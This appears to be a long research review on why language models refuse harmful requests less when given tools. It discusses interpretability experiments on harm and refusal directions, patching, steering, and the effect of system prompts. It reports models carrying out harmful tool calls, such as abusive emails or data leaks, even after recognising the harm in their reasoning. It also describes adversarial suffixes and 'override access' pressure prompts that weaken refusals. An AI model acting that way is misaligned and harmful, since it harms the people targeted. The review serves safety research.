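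The pattern of contributions was highly repeatable within a setting, correlating at 0.96 to 0.98 between halves of the data in every model except gpt-oss-20b. Between chat and tools, it correlated at only 0.11 to 0.45.

Correlations alone don't show that the neurons matter, so the researchers switched some of them off:

1. They selected the neurons whose contributions to the harm signal were larger with tools than in chat, and an equal number with the opposite pattern.
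2. They drew a random set of the same size, with a similar spread across layers and similar overall contributions.
3. They fixed each set in turn at its average activity on benign requests.
4. They measured how far the final layer's harm projection fell on harmful requests that had played no part in the selection.

In all seven models with a conventional architecture, the chat signal depended more on the chat neurons and the tool signal more on the tool neurons, as long as each set contained at least 800 neurons. The selected neurons also had a larger effect than the random set in every comparison. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, didn't show the pattern.

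The result didn't carry over to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In 8 of 28 comparisons, switching off the heads selected for the other setting did more damage than switching off a setting's own heads. In 6 of 28, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the selected ones. Other heads may compensate when a few are switched off, but the evidence for separate mechanisms is limited to neurons.

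Even there, it shows only that the harm signal has partly different sources, because the researchers measured the projection and not refusal. They also didn't run the same test on a long chat prompt about office work, which would show whether the split has anything to do with tools. Any large change of text is likely to activate different neurons, so such a prompt might produce a similar split without lowering refusal.

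### A higher threshold for refusing

If harmful requests remain distinguishable, tools may instead change how strong the harm signal has to be before the model refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues projected the chat and tool versions of each request onto a common harm direction and plotted the refusal rate against the projection. The refusal rate in chat was high across almost the whole range, but with tools it rose abruptly from low to high as the projection increased.

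A model's refusal threshold is the projection at which it refuses half the time. In every model, the threshold was higher with tools than in chat. The threshold with tools always fell within the range of the harmful requests' projections, so some of those requests lay below it and some above. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold lay below that whole range.

A simple curve illustrates the effect:

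R(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p − θ))),

where p is the projection, θ the threshold and k the steepness. Suppose chat has θ = 1 and k = 1, while the tool setting has θ = 6 and k = 2. The employee might ask for the unkind message to Dana, for a message inviting the whole office to mock her, or for a threat to burn down her house.

| Request | Projection | Refusal in chat (%) | Refusal with tools (%) | Difference (points) |
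|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unkind message | 4 | 95 | 2 | 93 |
| Invitation to mock her | 6 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| Threat of arson | 8 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The measured results broadly followed the same pattern. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm projections, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools, depending on the model. The gap was smaller for the third with the highest projections, though it narrowed least in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused few requests of any kind with tools.

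In the seven conventional models, tools also lowered the projections themselves for 81 to 100 per cent of requests, compared with chat. But tools move activations in many directions at once, and the shift along the harm direction was unremarkable, ranking between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions.

This shift can't explain the higher threshold. A tool request with a projection of 4 would typically have scored higher in chat, so it is probably more harmful than a chat request with the same score. Yet the model refuses the chat request more often. Correcting for the shift would widen the gap between the thresholds.

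### Could missing tools flatten the chat curve?

Chat refusals that come from missing tools would raise the low end of the chat curve and make it look flat. The earlier correction for unrelated refusals can be applied at each projection. If harm leads to refusal along the same curve F in both settings, and b is again the share of chat requests refused for unrelated reasons, then

R_chat = b + (1 − b)F, and R_chat − R_tool = b(1 − F) ≤ b.

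With b = 0.3 and the tool curve from the example, chat refusal would be 31 per cent for the unkind message, 65 per cent for the invitation to mock Dana and 99 per cent for the threat. The chat curve is flatter than the tool curve, but its threshold is only slightly lower, at about 5.5 instead of 6. If b is above one half, there is no chat threshold, even though the model treats harm exactly as it does with tools.

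The benign requests refused in chat suggest that this could have happened in gpt-oss-20b, but that b was at most 42 per cent in the other seven models. Under the formula, the gap at a given projection can't exceed b, yet the gap among the requests with the lowest projections was at least 43 points in every model. Missing tools therefore inflate the effect but probably don't create it.

This check relies on the same untested assumption about b as the earlier correction, and the lower projections with tools could contribute to the gap. The doubts about unexplained refusals and about counting a single call as compliance also apply here. The size of the threshold shift is therefore uncertain, but its direction is better supported.

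Rodríguez and colleagues also found that refusals with tools were generally easier to disrupt than refusals in chat.

### Do the studies disagree?

Pan and colleagues concluded that schemas weaken the model's internal refusal signals, while Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that information about harm survives. Both used the harm contrast just before the reply, and their results for Llama-3.1-8B agree in showing a partial loss.

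The two studies differ more on Qwen3-8B, where the chat direction scored 0.786 on Pan and colleagues' agent prompts and 0.896 on Rodríguez and colleagues' tool prompts. The requests came from different benchmarks and were placed in different prompts. Pan and colleagues' benign requests were also near-copies of the harmful ones, which may have made the two harder to tell apart. The choice of layer could also matter, because Rodríguez and colleagues used the deepest layer they examined, and in most models the chat and tool directions grew further apart with depth.

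Gupta and colleagues compared the chat and tool directions in another five models. The cosine was 0.21 in Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 0.26 that Rodríguez and colleagues found in the same model with different requests. It was 0.39 in Command R 7B and 0.74 to 0.80 in the other three models. The angle between the directions varies greatly between models, and it can also depend on the requests. In both Gemma 4 models, the cosine rose from below 0.3 on AgentHarm to about 0.65 on the privacy scenarios.

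A more useful question is how much of the fall in refusal the weaker separation could explain. As a rough model, suppose that harmful and benign scores form bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart, and that the model refuses any request more than t standard deviations above the benign mean. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and refusal rate = Φ(d − t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations from its mean. The chat figures for Llama-3.1-8B determine d and t. Keeping t fixed and using the lower AUROCs gives the refusal rate we would expect if tools had only made harmful requests harder to distinguish.

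| Llama-3.1-8B | Pan and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in chat | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| AUROC with tools, chat direction | 0.740 | 0.809 |
| AUROC with tools, tool direction | 0.834 | 0.892 |
| Refusal in chat (%) | 58 | 94 |
| Expected refusal with tools (%) | 17 to 31 | 70 to 85 |
| Measured refusal with tools (%) | 3 | 10 |

Weaker separation could account for half or more of the fall in refusal on Pan and colleagues' figures, but it accounts for less than a third on Rodríguez and colleagues' figures. In both, refusal falls further than the loss of separation predicts, so something else must have changed. The calculation treats one direction as the model's entire representation of harm, which is certainly too simple. But Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop in AUROC of the eight models, so weaker recognition probably explains less of the fall in the others.

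### What models answer when someone asks

Asking a model whether an action is harmful avoids having to interpret its activations. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. Neither page is alarming by itself.

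The researchers showed the same models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With extended reasoning, the models said to stop in 90 to 97 per cent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of benign ones. As agents, they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harmful tasks. In 81 to 89 per cent of those cases, they had said to stop when asked. They often noted the danger in their reasoning before confirming the booking.

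Without extended reasoning, recognition was much weaker. The models' answer was to stop in 62 to 73 per cent of harmful tasks, but also in 38 to 44 per cent of benign ones. This matters for the activation studies because Rodríguez and colleagues switched extended reasoning off where they could.

A question can also prompt a judgment the model would not otherwise have made. Zhou and colleagues therefore paused one DeepSeek model just before it confirmed a booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. When the model had read the crucial fact in an earlier email, it said to stop in only 2 to 14 per cent of harmful tasks. A model can therefore recognise harm when asked about it separately but miss it when about to act.

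These agents saw web pages rather than tool schemas, and they had to combine two facts to discover the harm. The experiment by Nawal and colleagues is a closer parallel. A third of the harmful calls in it came with a written refusal, so the models evidently recognised a reason to refuse but made the call anyway. Results from the safeguard built by Pan and colleagues point the other way, since its judge blocked fewer harmful requests on average when it read schemas than when it read plain text. Tools can therefore make some models worse at recognising harm, while other models recognise it and still act.

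### Unfamiliar input or an altered decision

If models had stopped recognising harm, the natural explanation would be that unfamiliar schemas obscured the request. Clearer tool descriptions or safety training on similar prompts should then help models recognise the harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, separation dropped and then recovered when Pan and colleagues flattened the schemas, which fits this explanation. In most of the other models, separation seems to have dropped too little to explain why refusal fell.

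If models register harm and still don't refuse, the change is in how they decide whether to refuse. Competing instructions could cause this, as could tool-use training that makes models more inclined to call a tool. The threshold result fits both explanations, because an inclination to make the call would affect the decision most where the harm signal is weak.

Distribution shift could still be the cause if a model recognises harm but decides differently when tools are present. Zhao and colleagues lowered refusal by removing the template's closing markers, which shows that the step from recognition to refusal can depend on familiar text. A model might recognise harm in any format but have learned to refuse only in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most of the shift along a refusal direction had already happened when the prompt only listed tools and asked for prose, so the change doesn't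 require an instruction to act.

Measuring at the end of the user's request would help to separate these accounts. The tool studies measured mainly just before the reply, where harm and refusal are hardest to tell apart. If the template places the schemas before the request, the model has already processed them by the request's last token. A normal harm signal at that token, followed by a weak refusal signal a few tokens later, would place the failure in the decision to refuse. A harm signal already weak at that token would mean the schemas had interfered with recognition.

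## Whether the internal refusal signal weakens, and what restoring it does

If tools lower refusal by weakening a signal inside the model, restoring that signal should restore refusal. Gupta and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the signal as the projection on the harm contrast, in chat and with tools, and then reset the value with tools to the chat value. The signal weakened with tools in four models and predicted unsafe calls in all five, but restoring it prevented most unsafe calls in only one.

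### One request in three settings

The benchmark has 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears three times, once in plain chat, once with tools and ordinary wording, and once with tools and added pressure, such as a claim to have override access. Half the requests are harmful, which gives 384 matched triples for measuring refusal.

Each field has five tools, such as one that retrieves a patient record and one that starts a wire transfer. A short program for each tool checks the arguments of every call and marks the call unsafe if they break a rule. A call for a patient record breaks the rule if it requests protected health information. Other rules look for a missing approval number, personal data in outgoing text, or words such as "evade" and "bypass". The programs are deterministic, but they can be wrong. They marked 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of benign runs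 as unsafe, depending on the model, and they would pass a fraudulent transfer with a plausible approval number.

The main measure is conditioned divergence:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

If a model refuses 200 requests in chat but makes unsafe calls for 50 of them when it has tools, D is 25 per cent. D excludes requests that the model answered in chat. The next table gives the results as percentages. Its fourth column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often requests that a model answered in chat led to unsafe calls.

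| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls for requests answered in chat | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe call less likely, but only by about 10 percentage points in Qwen. Pressure added at most 14 percentage points to the divergence, so most of the failure was already present with ordinary wording.

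Command R's low figure doesn't show that it chose its calls carefully, because every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but also for only 40 per cent of benign ones, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. Models are also hard to compare because each one's divergence covers only the requests it refused in chat, and these differ between models. Mistral refused the fewest in chat, and if those were the most blatant requests, they were easier to refuse again with tools.

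### Weakening, rotation and a common shift

The projection on the chat harm contrast can be lower for several reasons. These can be illustrated with the toy model, which has two numbers per activation and a chat direction of (0.6, 0.8).

| Setting | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Difference | Harmful projection | Gap between projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | 7.2 | 5 |
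| Tools, weaker signal | (2.8, 4.4) | (1, 2) | (1.8, 2.4) | 5.2 | 3 |
| Tools, rotated signal | (6, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | 5.2 | 3 |
| Tools, common shift | (2.8, 4.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (3, 4) | 5.2 | 5 |

The harmful projection falls from 7.2 to 5.2 in all three tool settings. When the signal weakens, the difference between harmful and benign requests keeps its direction but shrinks from 5 units to 3. When the signal rotates, the difference stays 5 units long but has a cosine of 0.6 to the chat direction. The model still separates the requests just as well, but anything that uses only the chat direction misses part of the separation. In a common shift, tools move harmful and benign requests by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

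The table below shows the results for the five models. The t value is the average drop in the harmful projection divided by its standard error, so values well above 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. The cosine compares the harm contrast in chat with the one computed from tool prompts. The last column is the AUROC for predicting an unsafe call from a low projection.

| Model | Drop in projection (t) | Cosine between chat and tool directions | AUROC for unsafe calls |
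|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 9.7 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.86 |

The projection fell in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. The drop was modest, at about a fifth of the distance between harmful and benign requests in chat for Mistral and about a sixth for Gemma.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tools weaken the refusal signal in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma along a direction that chat and tool use share, whereas in Command R and Llama the direction rotates. The two groups differ clearly, though a cosine of 0.74 still leaves an angle of about 42 degrees. Command R's harmful projection also fell, more reliably than in any other model.

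The claim that the signal shrinks is less well supported than the claim about rotation. The drop was measured only on harmful requests, and a cosine doesn't measure length, so a shift that affected harmful and benign requests equally would produce the same drop and the same cosine. Reporting the drop for benign requests as well would show whether the signal shrinks.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that tools suppress an existing safety representation in those three models instead of engaging a separate one. But the mechanism can differ even when the direction is shared, because different neurons can write to the same direction. The neuron experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that they do.

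### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 makes the projection a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that a low projection causes the unsafe call, because something else could produce both. Suppose the employee writes, "Structured output only: email tool, Dana, nobody can stand her." This message might lower the projection because its clipped wording doesn't look like a typical harmful request, and separately make a call more likely because it asks for one. The projection would then predict the call even if changing the projection had no effect on whether the model made it.

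A quarter of the benchmark's prompts use a structured style. One begins with an instruction to return only structured output, then mentions the student record tool, the private details and the lack of an authorisation note. The AUROC could therefore partly reflect differences in request style.

Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell calls made for harmful requests from calls made for neutral versions of the same requests. A projection onto a single direction inside the model achieved an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the model, while a classifier given only short runs of characters from the request achieved 0.97 to 0.98. This task was easier than predicting which harmful requests lead to unsafe calls, because the neutral versions left out the harmful topic. Still, the result shows that an internal signal can predict calls well without adding any information beyond the text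 of the request.

Llama-3.1-70B is another reason not to read too much into prediction. Its projection predicted unsafe calls better than any other model's, yet tools didn't lower that projection on average, so a general drop along this direction doesn't explain why Llama called tools for requests it had refused in chat.

### Putting the signal back

Activation patching tests causation directly. For 300 harmful tool prompts per model, Gupta and colleagues replaced the projection at one layer with its value from the matching chat prompt and had the model reply again. The table gives the results as percentages. The middle three columns are percentages of the runs that were unsafe before patching, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

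| Model | Unsafe before patching | Became safe | Safe call instead | No call at all | Unsafe among calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 90 | 3 | 87 | 80 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 6 | 29 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 96 |

The patch made a similar number of unsafe runs safe in both models, about 35 of Gemma's 39 and about 36 of Qwen's 150. Gemma looks like an exception because it had far fewer unsafe runs to begin with.

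Patching made 13 per cent of Llama's unsafe runs safe, even though tools had hardly changed its average projection and there was little to restore. The patch must have raised the projection on some requests and lowered it on others. Some of the reversions may have occurred only because any small disturbance changes some replies. Gupta and colleagues used random directions as a control for ablation but report no such control for patching. If a random patch also made a tenth of unsafe runs safe, the results for Qwen and Mistral would look considerably weaker.

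Gupta and colleagues stress that in most reversions the model made no call rather than a safer one, and they treat this as a limitation. However, making no call is usually the right way to refuse a harmful request. When the employee asks the assistant to send Dana a cruel email, no email should go out. A patch that prevents the call would be a poor safeguard only if it also prevented ordinary calls. The patching experiment covers only harmful requests, so it does not show whether that happens.

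The unsafe calls that remained after patching are also hard to interpret. The fall in refusal may have another cause, or the patch may have restored too little, since it changes only one number at one layer. In the toy example of rotation, restoring the projection moves the harmful mean from (6, 2) to (7.2, 3.6). The projection is 7.2 again, as in chat, but the chat activation is (4, 6), so the first coordinate is now further from its chat value and the second is still well below it.

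A single projection doesn't capture every property of a refusal, and research on refusal in chat suggests that the missing properties could matter. Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different type of refusal without changing the topic, then used the rewritten prompts to build new steering directions for Gemma-2-9B. In four of six cases, steering with the new direction shifted the model's stated reason for refusing towards the intended one.

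Rodríguez and colleagues disrupted refusals instead of restoring them. They took prompts that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then added a string of text and adjusted it step by step until the model complied. This attack overcame refusals with tools more often, and in fewer steps, than refusals in chat. Refusals with tools were also easier to overcome when they removed an increasing share of a direction from the activations. Both results suggest that refusals with tools are closer to the point where the model complies. A weaker refusal signal would explain this, but so would the higher refusal threshold they found.

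### What steering costs in ordinary tool use

The steering experiment includes a comparison with benign requests, which the patching experiment lacks. Gupta and colleagues added the harm contrast to activations in tool mode at several strengths, scaled to each model's activations. The table shows every strength above zero at which fewer than a quarter of outputs were unusable, except the weakest one for Qwen. Figures are percentages before and after steering.

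| Model and strength | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on benign requests | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 450 | 54 → 24 | 66 → 48 | 0 → 8 |
| Mistral-7B, 5 | 27 → 17 | 51 → 52 | 3 → 3 |
| Mistral-7B, 11 | 27 → 1 | 51 → 5 | 3 → 8 |
| Command R 7B, 49 | 12 → 4 | 42 → 40 | 3 → 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 12,162 | 12 → 4 | 39 → 7 | 22 → 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 9 | 52 → 36 | 93 → 71 | 3 → 23 |
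| Llama-3.1-70B, 20 | 52 → 2 | 93 → 12 | 3 → 41 |

Mild steering was somewhat selective. It removed more than a third of Mistral's unsafe calls without reducing benign tool use. It removed more than half of Qwen's unsafe calls, but also about a quarter of its benign ones. Command R kept nearly all its benign calls but refused many more benign requests.

Stronger steering did not selectively remove unsafe calls. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine tenths of benign ones. In Qwen, half the outputs were already unusable at that point. Gemma lost a larger share of its benign calls than of its unsafe ones, which suggests that its 90 per cent success under patching came from a general reluctance to call tools. Pan and colleagues found a similar limit when they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the Schema Direction.

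The direction thus seems to affect whether these models act at all more than whether they distinguish harmful from harmless actions. If the signal had only weakened and the rest of the decision worked as in chat, the right amount of steering should have restored refusals of harmful requests and left benign calls mostly unaffected. Mistral comes closest to this at the lower steering strength, but 17 per cent of harmful requests still end in an unsafe call.

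### Did the experiment find the right direction?

All these interventions depend on the model using the direction when it refuses. Arditi and colleagues called a candidate a refusal direction only if it met three conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it had to barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and it had to come from the first 80 per cent of the model's layers. They excluded later layers because a direction close to the output may represent the opening words of a refusal, such as "I", rather than the decision to refuse.

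The second condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the model's probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after removing the direction. It is zero if nothing changes, and the limit is 0.1. The table shows how the five directions did on the first two conditions, and how many of all the layers in the range searched met the KL limit.

| Model | Benign requests refused after adding the direction (%) | KL after removing it | Layers within the KL limit |
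|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 41, with half the outputs unusable | 0.04 | 8 of 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0.28 | 11 of 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33 | 1.59 | 4 of 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 11.34 | 0 of 32 |

All five directions come from layers between 81 and 84 per cent of the way through the model, so none meets all three conditions. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so choosing the layer with the largest gap between the means tends to favour late layers, whether or not refusal depends on them. Qwen and Llama had layers within the KL limit, and repeating the patching there would show whether the choice of layer made restoration look less effective than it is.

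Ablation raises more serious doubts, because in chat it increased refusal in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of the expected effect. Random directions changed refusal by no more than 2 points in any model, so the increase isn't just the result of disturbing the model. In Llama, removing the harm contrast lowered refusal from 69 to 62 per cent, while removing the overall average activation, which isn't specific to harm, lowered it to 34 per cent.

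If the direction holds back unsafe tool calls, removing it should produce more of them. That clearly happened only in Command R, where unsafe calls rose from 12 to 18 per cent. They fell from 46 to 24 per cent in Qwen and from 45 to 36 per cent in Llama. Mistral's small rise was within the margin of error, and Gemma stopped producing usable output. Adding the direction in Qwen also roughly halved unsafe calls, so the simplest reading is that both interventions disturbed tool calling in general.

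Restoring this projection at this layer rarely restores refusal, but a direction that passed the standard checks might do better. The patching results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that a lost refusal signal explains the gap.

Llama's varying baseline adds some further uncertainty. Its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29 per cent in the main experiment, 45 per cent in the ablation test, 52 per cent in the steering test and 61 per cent in the patching test. The other models' rates varied by less than 10 percentage points.

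### Wording that changes along with the tools

The three prompts in a triple have the same intent but are worded differently. The tool prompts name tools, which the chat prompts never mention. In one tool prompt, the user asks whether the client profile tool can help him "quietly see sensitive client details" outside his normal access. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these differences in wording, they can't attribute the failures to the tools themselves.

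The difference in wording could affect the projection as well as the calls. If a question about what a tool can do sounds less harmful than a demand for confidential data, the signal would weaken even without a schema in the prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the wording of each task the same, so wording can't explain their finding that refusal falls when tools are present. The internal measurements don't include a prompt with the tool wording but no tools, or one with the chat wording and tools.

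The benign prompts may create a related problem. In one published example, a benign chat prompt asks for an explanation of public guidelines on mild asthma, while a harmful one tells the model to pull a student's academic history and email it. If such pairs are typical, the contrast between harmful and benign prompts is partly a contrast between requests for an action and requests for an explanation. Adding the direction would then discourage or encourage tool calls for reasons unrelated to harm, which would fit the loss of benign tool use under steering.

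Missing tools may also explain the refusal in the student example. Llama's entire reply in chat was "I can't fulfill that request," which would be true of any request to email a record, since it had no way to send one. The models refused at most 1 per cent of benign chat prompts, far fewer than on AgentHarm, but that is weak evidence against this explanation if the benign prompts mostly asked for information that a model can give without tools.

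### Steering with a direction learned from written refusals

Nawal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the refusal contrast, which they estimated with the web tool removed. They left out refusals that mentioned only a lack of ability. They then restored the tool, steered along the resulting direction, and subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction at the same strength.

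| Model | Change in tool calls beyond the random direction (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −71.4 | −75.9 to −66.8 |
| Hermes-3-8B | −33.3 | −37.6 to −28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.8 | −7.7 to −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.9 | +8.8 to +15.0 |

The other three models gave no usable comparison. Mistral-7B called the tool too rarely for steering to reduce its calls further, and in Llama-3.2-3B and Granite-3.1-8B the random direction had such a large effect that it left no room to measure any other effect.

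In Mistral-Nemo, a direction estimated only from written replies had a very large effect on tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models choose their words and their tool calls through entirely separate processes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased calls. But in every model, the direction for refusing in text pointed away from the direction for making a call, so based on the geometry alone, calls should have fallen in all of them.

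Hermes-3-8B is a retrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, so their different results might mean that later training determines how closely written refusal and tool calls are connected. But Nawal and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model, which may account for some of the difference. Their fine-tuning pilot, which trained models on written refusals, also worked in only some models.

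They also chose each strength using the same requests on which they measured its effect. A second experiment in the same work shows how much this can inflate a result. They removed a direction associated with the harmful operation in a request, such as explaining how to make a drug. On the requests used to choose the layer, removal increased tool calls by 36 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 51 points in Granite-3.1-8B. On requests not used for that choice, the increases were 2 and 8 points. They did not test steering along the text-refusal direction on separate requests, so its effect in Mistral-Nemo may be much smaller on new ones.

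### Neutral instructions also lower refusal

Some of what these studies attribute to tools may happen whenever a prompt contains extra instructions. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests could reduce refusal in models of several types and sizes. It describes this as a conflict between following instructions and staying safe, which is the competing-objectives explanation applied to a setting without tools.

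The paper also examined the internals of Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than those in the tool studies. Neutral instructions shifted the geometry of refusal. With those instructions present, a steering vector estimated from prompts without them was not enough to restore refusal, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did restore it.

This closely resembles the patching result, in which a direction estimated in chat restored few refusals in tool prompts. The similarity suggests that the patching failure may not be specific to tools. A direction estimated in one context may be the wrong one to use in another, particularly in models such as Command R and Llama-3.1-70B, where the harm contrast had rotated. Patching along a direction estimated from tool prompts would test this.

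*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines another case without tools, using the probability that the reply begins with "I" as a proxy for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this probability fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 when the prompt demanded a single letter. Switching off attention heads could restore it in Llama, but it stayed near zero in Qwen3-8B.

However, extra instructions probably do not account for the whole effect of tools. The agent prompt that Rodríguez and colleagues used also consisted of instructions, but it had no consistent effect on refusal without tools, whereas listing the tools lowered refusal in all eight models. The prompt and the tool list also differed in length and content. A closer comparison would give one model the same harmful request twice, once with a list of tools and once with neutral instructions of equal length, and estimate a separate harm contrast in each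 setting. If both additions lowered refusal and rotated the contrast by similar amounts, the effect of tools would be one example of a broader sensitivity to added text.

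## Operator system prompts and long tool outputs

An office assistant's prompt differs from a chat in more than its tool schemas. The operator's instructions come before anything the employee types, and in a long task the tool outputs can grow to many times the length of the employee's request. Either could make the model refuse less often, even without tool schemas. Both are mostly ordinary language, so the model may respond to their meaning as well as to how unfamiliar they look.

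### What the operator asks for

A system prompt can give the model a role, encourage it to use its tools, or tell it to be careful. The role seems to matter little. In the AgentHarm experiment, an agent prompt had no consistent effect on refusal when the model had no tools, and Pan and colleagues found that a role description barely changed the harm signal.

Instructions about tool use matter more once the model has tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested their six models with three versions of the operator prompt:

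1. The neutral version describes the model's role and tools, and tells it to use them to help the user.
2. The safety version adds that the model should check that each action is authorised, leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and explain a refusal instead of calling tools.
3. The tool-encouraging version adds that the model should call tools proactively and before it answers.

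The table gives the percentage of runs without a forbidden tool call. The last column compares each model's best and worst prompts by the number of safe runs per unsafe run (the odds).

| Model | Safety | Neutral | Tool-encouraging | Range (points) | Best odds divided by worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 31 | 16 | 57 | 14.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 23 | 15 | 45 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 30 | 25 | 39 | 5.3 |
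| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57 | 33 | 24 | 33 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 21 | 50 | 29 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 80 | 74 | 21 | 6.7 |

The safety wording made all six models safer, and the tool-encouraging wording made five of them less safe. Every version of the prompt told the model to use its tools, so the experiment measures the effect of changing an operator prompt, not the effect of having one.

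Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that Claude's safety comes largely from training, because its refusal rate varies least across system prompts, and that much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. But a range in percentage points depends on where a model starts. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of refusing by 7. A model that refuses half the time will then refuse 88 per cent of the time, while one that already refuses 95 per cent of the time will rise only to 99. Measured by odds, Claude is more sensitive to wording than Kimi, Grok or DeepSeek. For the same reason, a system prompt looks more powerful with tools than in chat, where most models already refuse nearly everything.

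DeepSeek became safer when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, mainly because it used them less. The share of its runs with no tool calls rose from 7 to 35 per cent, and nobody has explained this rise. Among runs with at least one call, the share with no forbidden calls rose only from 14 to 22 per cent.

The safety wording had a similar effect on DeepSeek. Its overall rate rose by 17 points, but the rate among runs in which it made a call rose by only 5. Making no call is often the right response in this benchmark, so the improvement may still be real.

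On harmless control tasks, the tool-encouraging wording raised the rate of forbidden calls from 1.8 to 7.7 per cent, so it makes models call tools more freely whatever the user wants. The safety wording left that rate almost unchanged, at 1.9 per cent. These figures cover only forbidden calls, so they don't show whether the more cautious models still finished the harmless work.

### The same comparison in open models

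Gupta and colleagues also used neutral, safety and tool-encouraging system prompts. The next table shows their conditioned divergence, which is the percentage of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 39 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | 23 | 49 |
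| Command R 7B | 8 | 4 | 18 |

The safety prompt lowered divergence in every model and nearly eliminated it in Gemma, but Qwen still made unsafe calls for 39 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. In Mistral, divergence fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

Compared with the neutral prompt, encouraging tool use raised divergence in Mistral and Command R and lowered it in the other three models. These differences are hard to interpret because each figure covers at most 128 requests. Gupta and colleagues also wrote separate prompts for each combination of conditions, so the requests may differ from column to column.

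The system prompt also applied to the chat version of each request. If the safety prompt made a model refuse more in chat, it added requests to the group used to measure divergence. The model was probably least likely to refuse those extra requests, and so most likely to make an unsafe call in response to them. The safety prompt may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

### A safety warning that raised harmful calls

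Safety instructions don't always help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested two defences on four small models with a web-fetching tool. One was a standard safety prompt written for Llama 2, added to the system prompt. The other was a sentence in the tool's description telling the model not to use the tool to retrieve harmful, illegal or dangerous content. The table shows the percentage of 296 harmful requests for which each model called the tool.

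| Model | No added defence | Restriction in tool description | Warning in system prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2 | 56.1 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9 | 59.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.6 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 35.8 |

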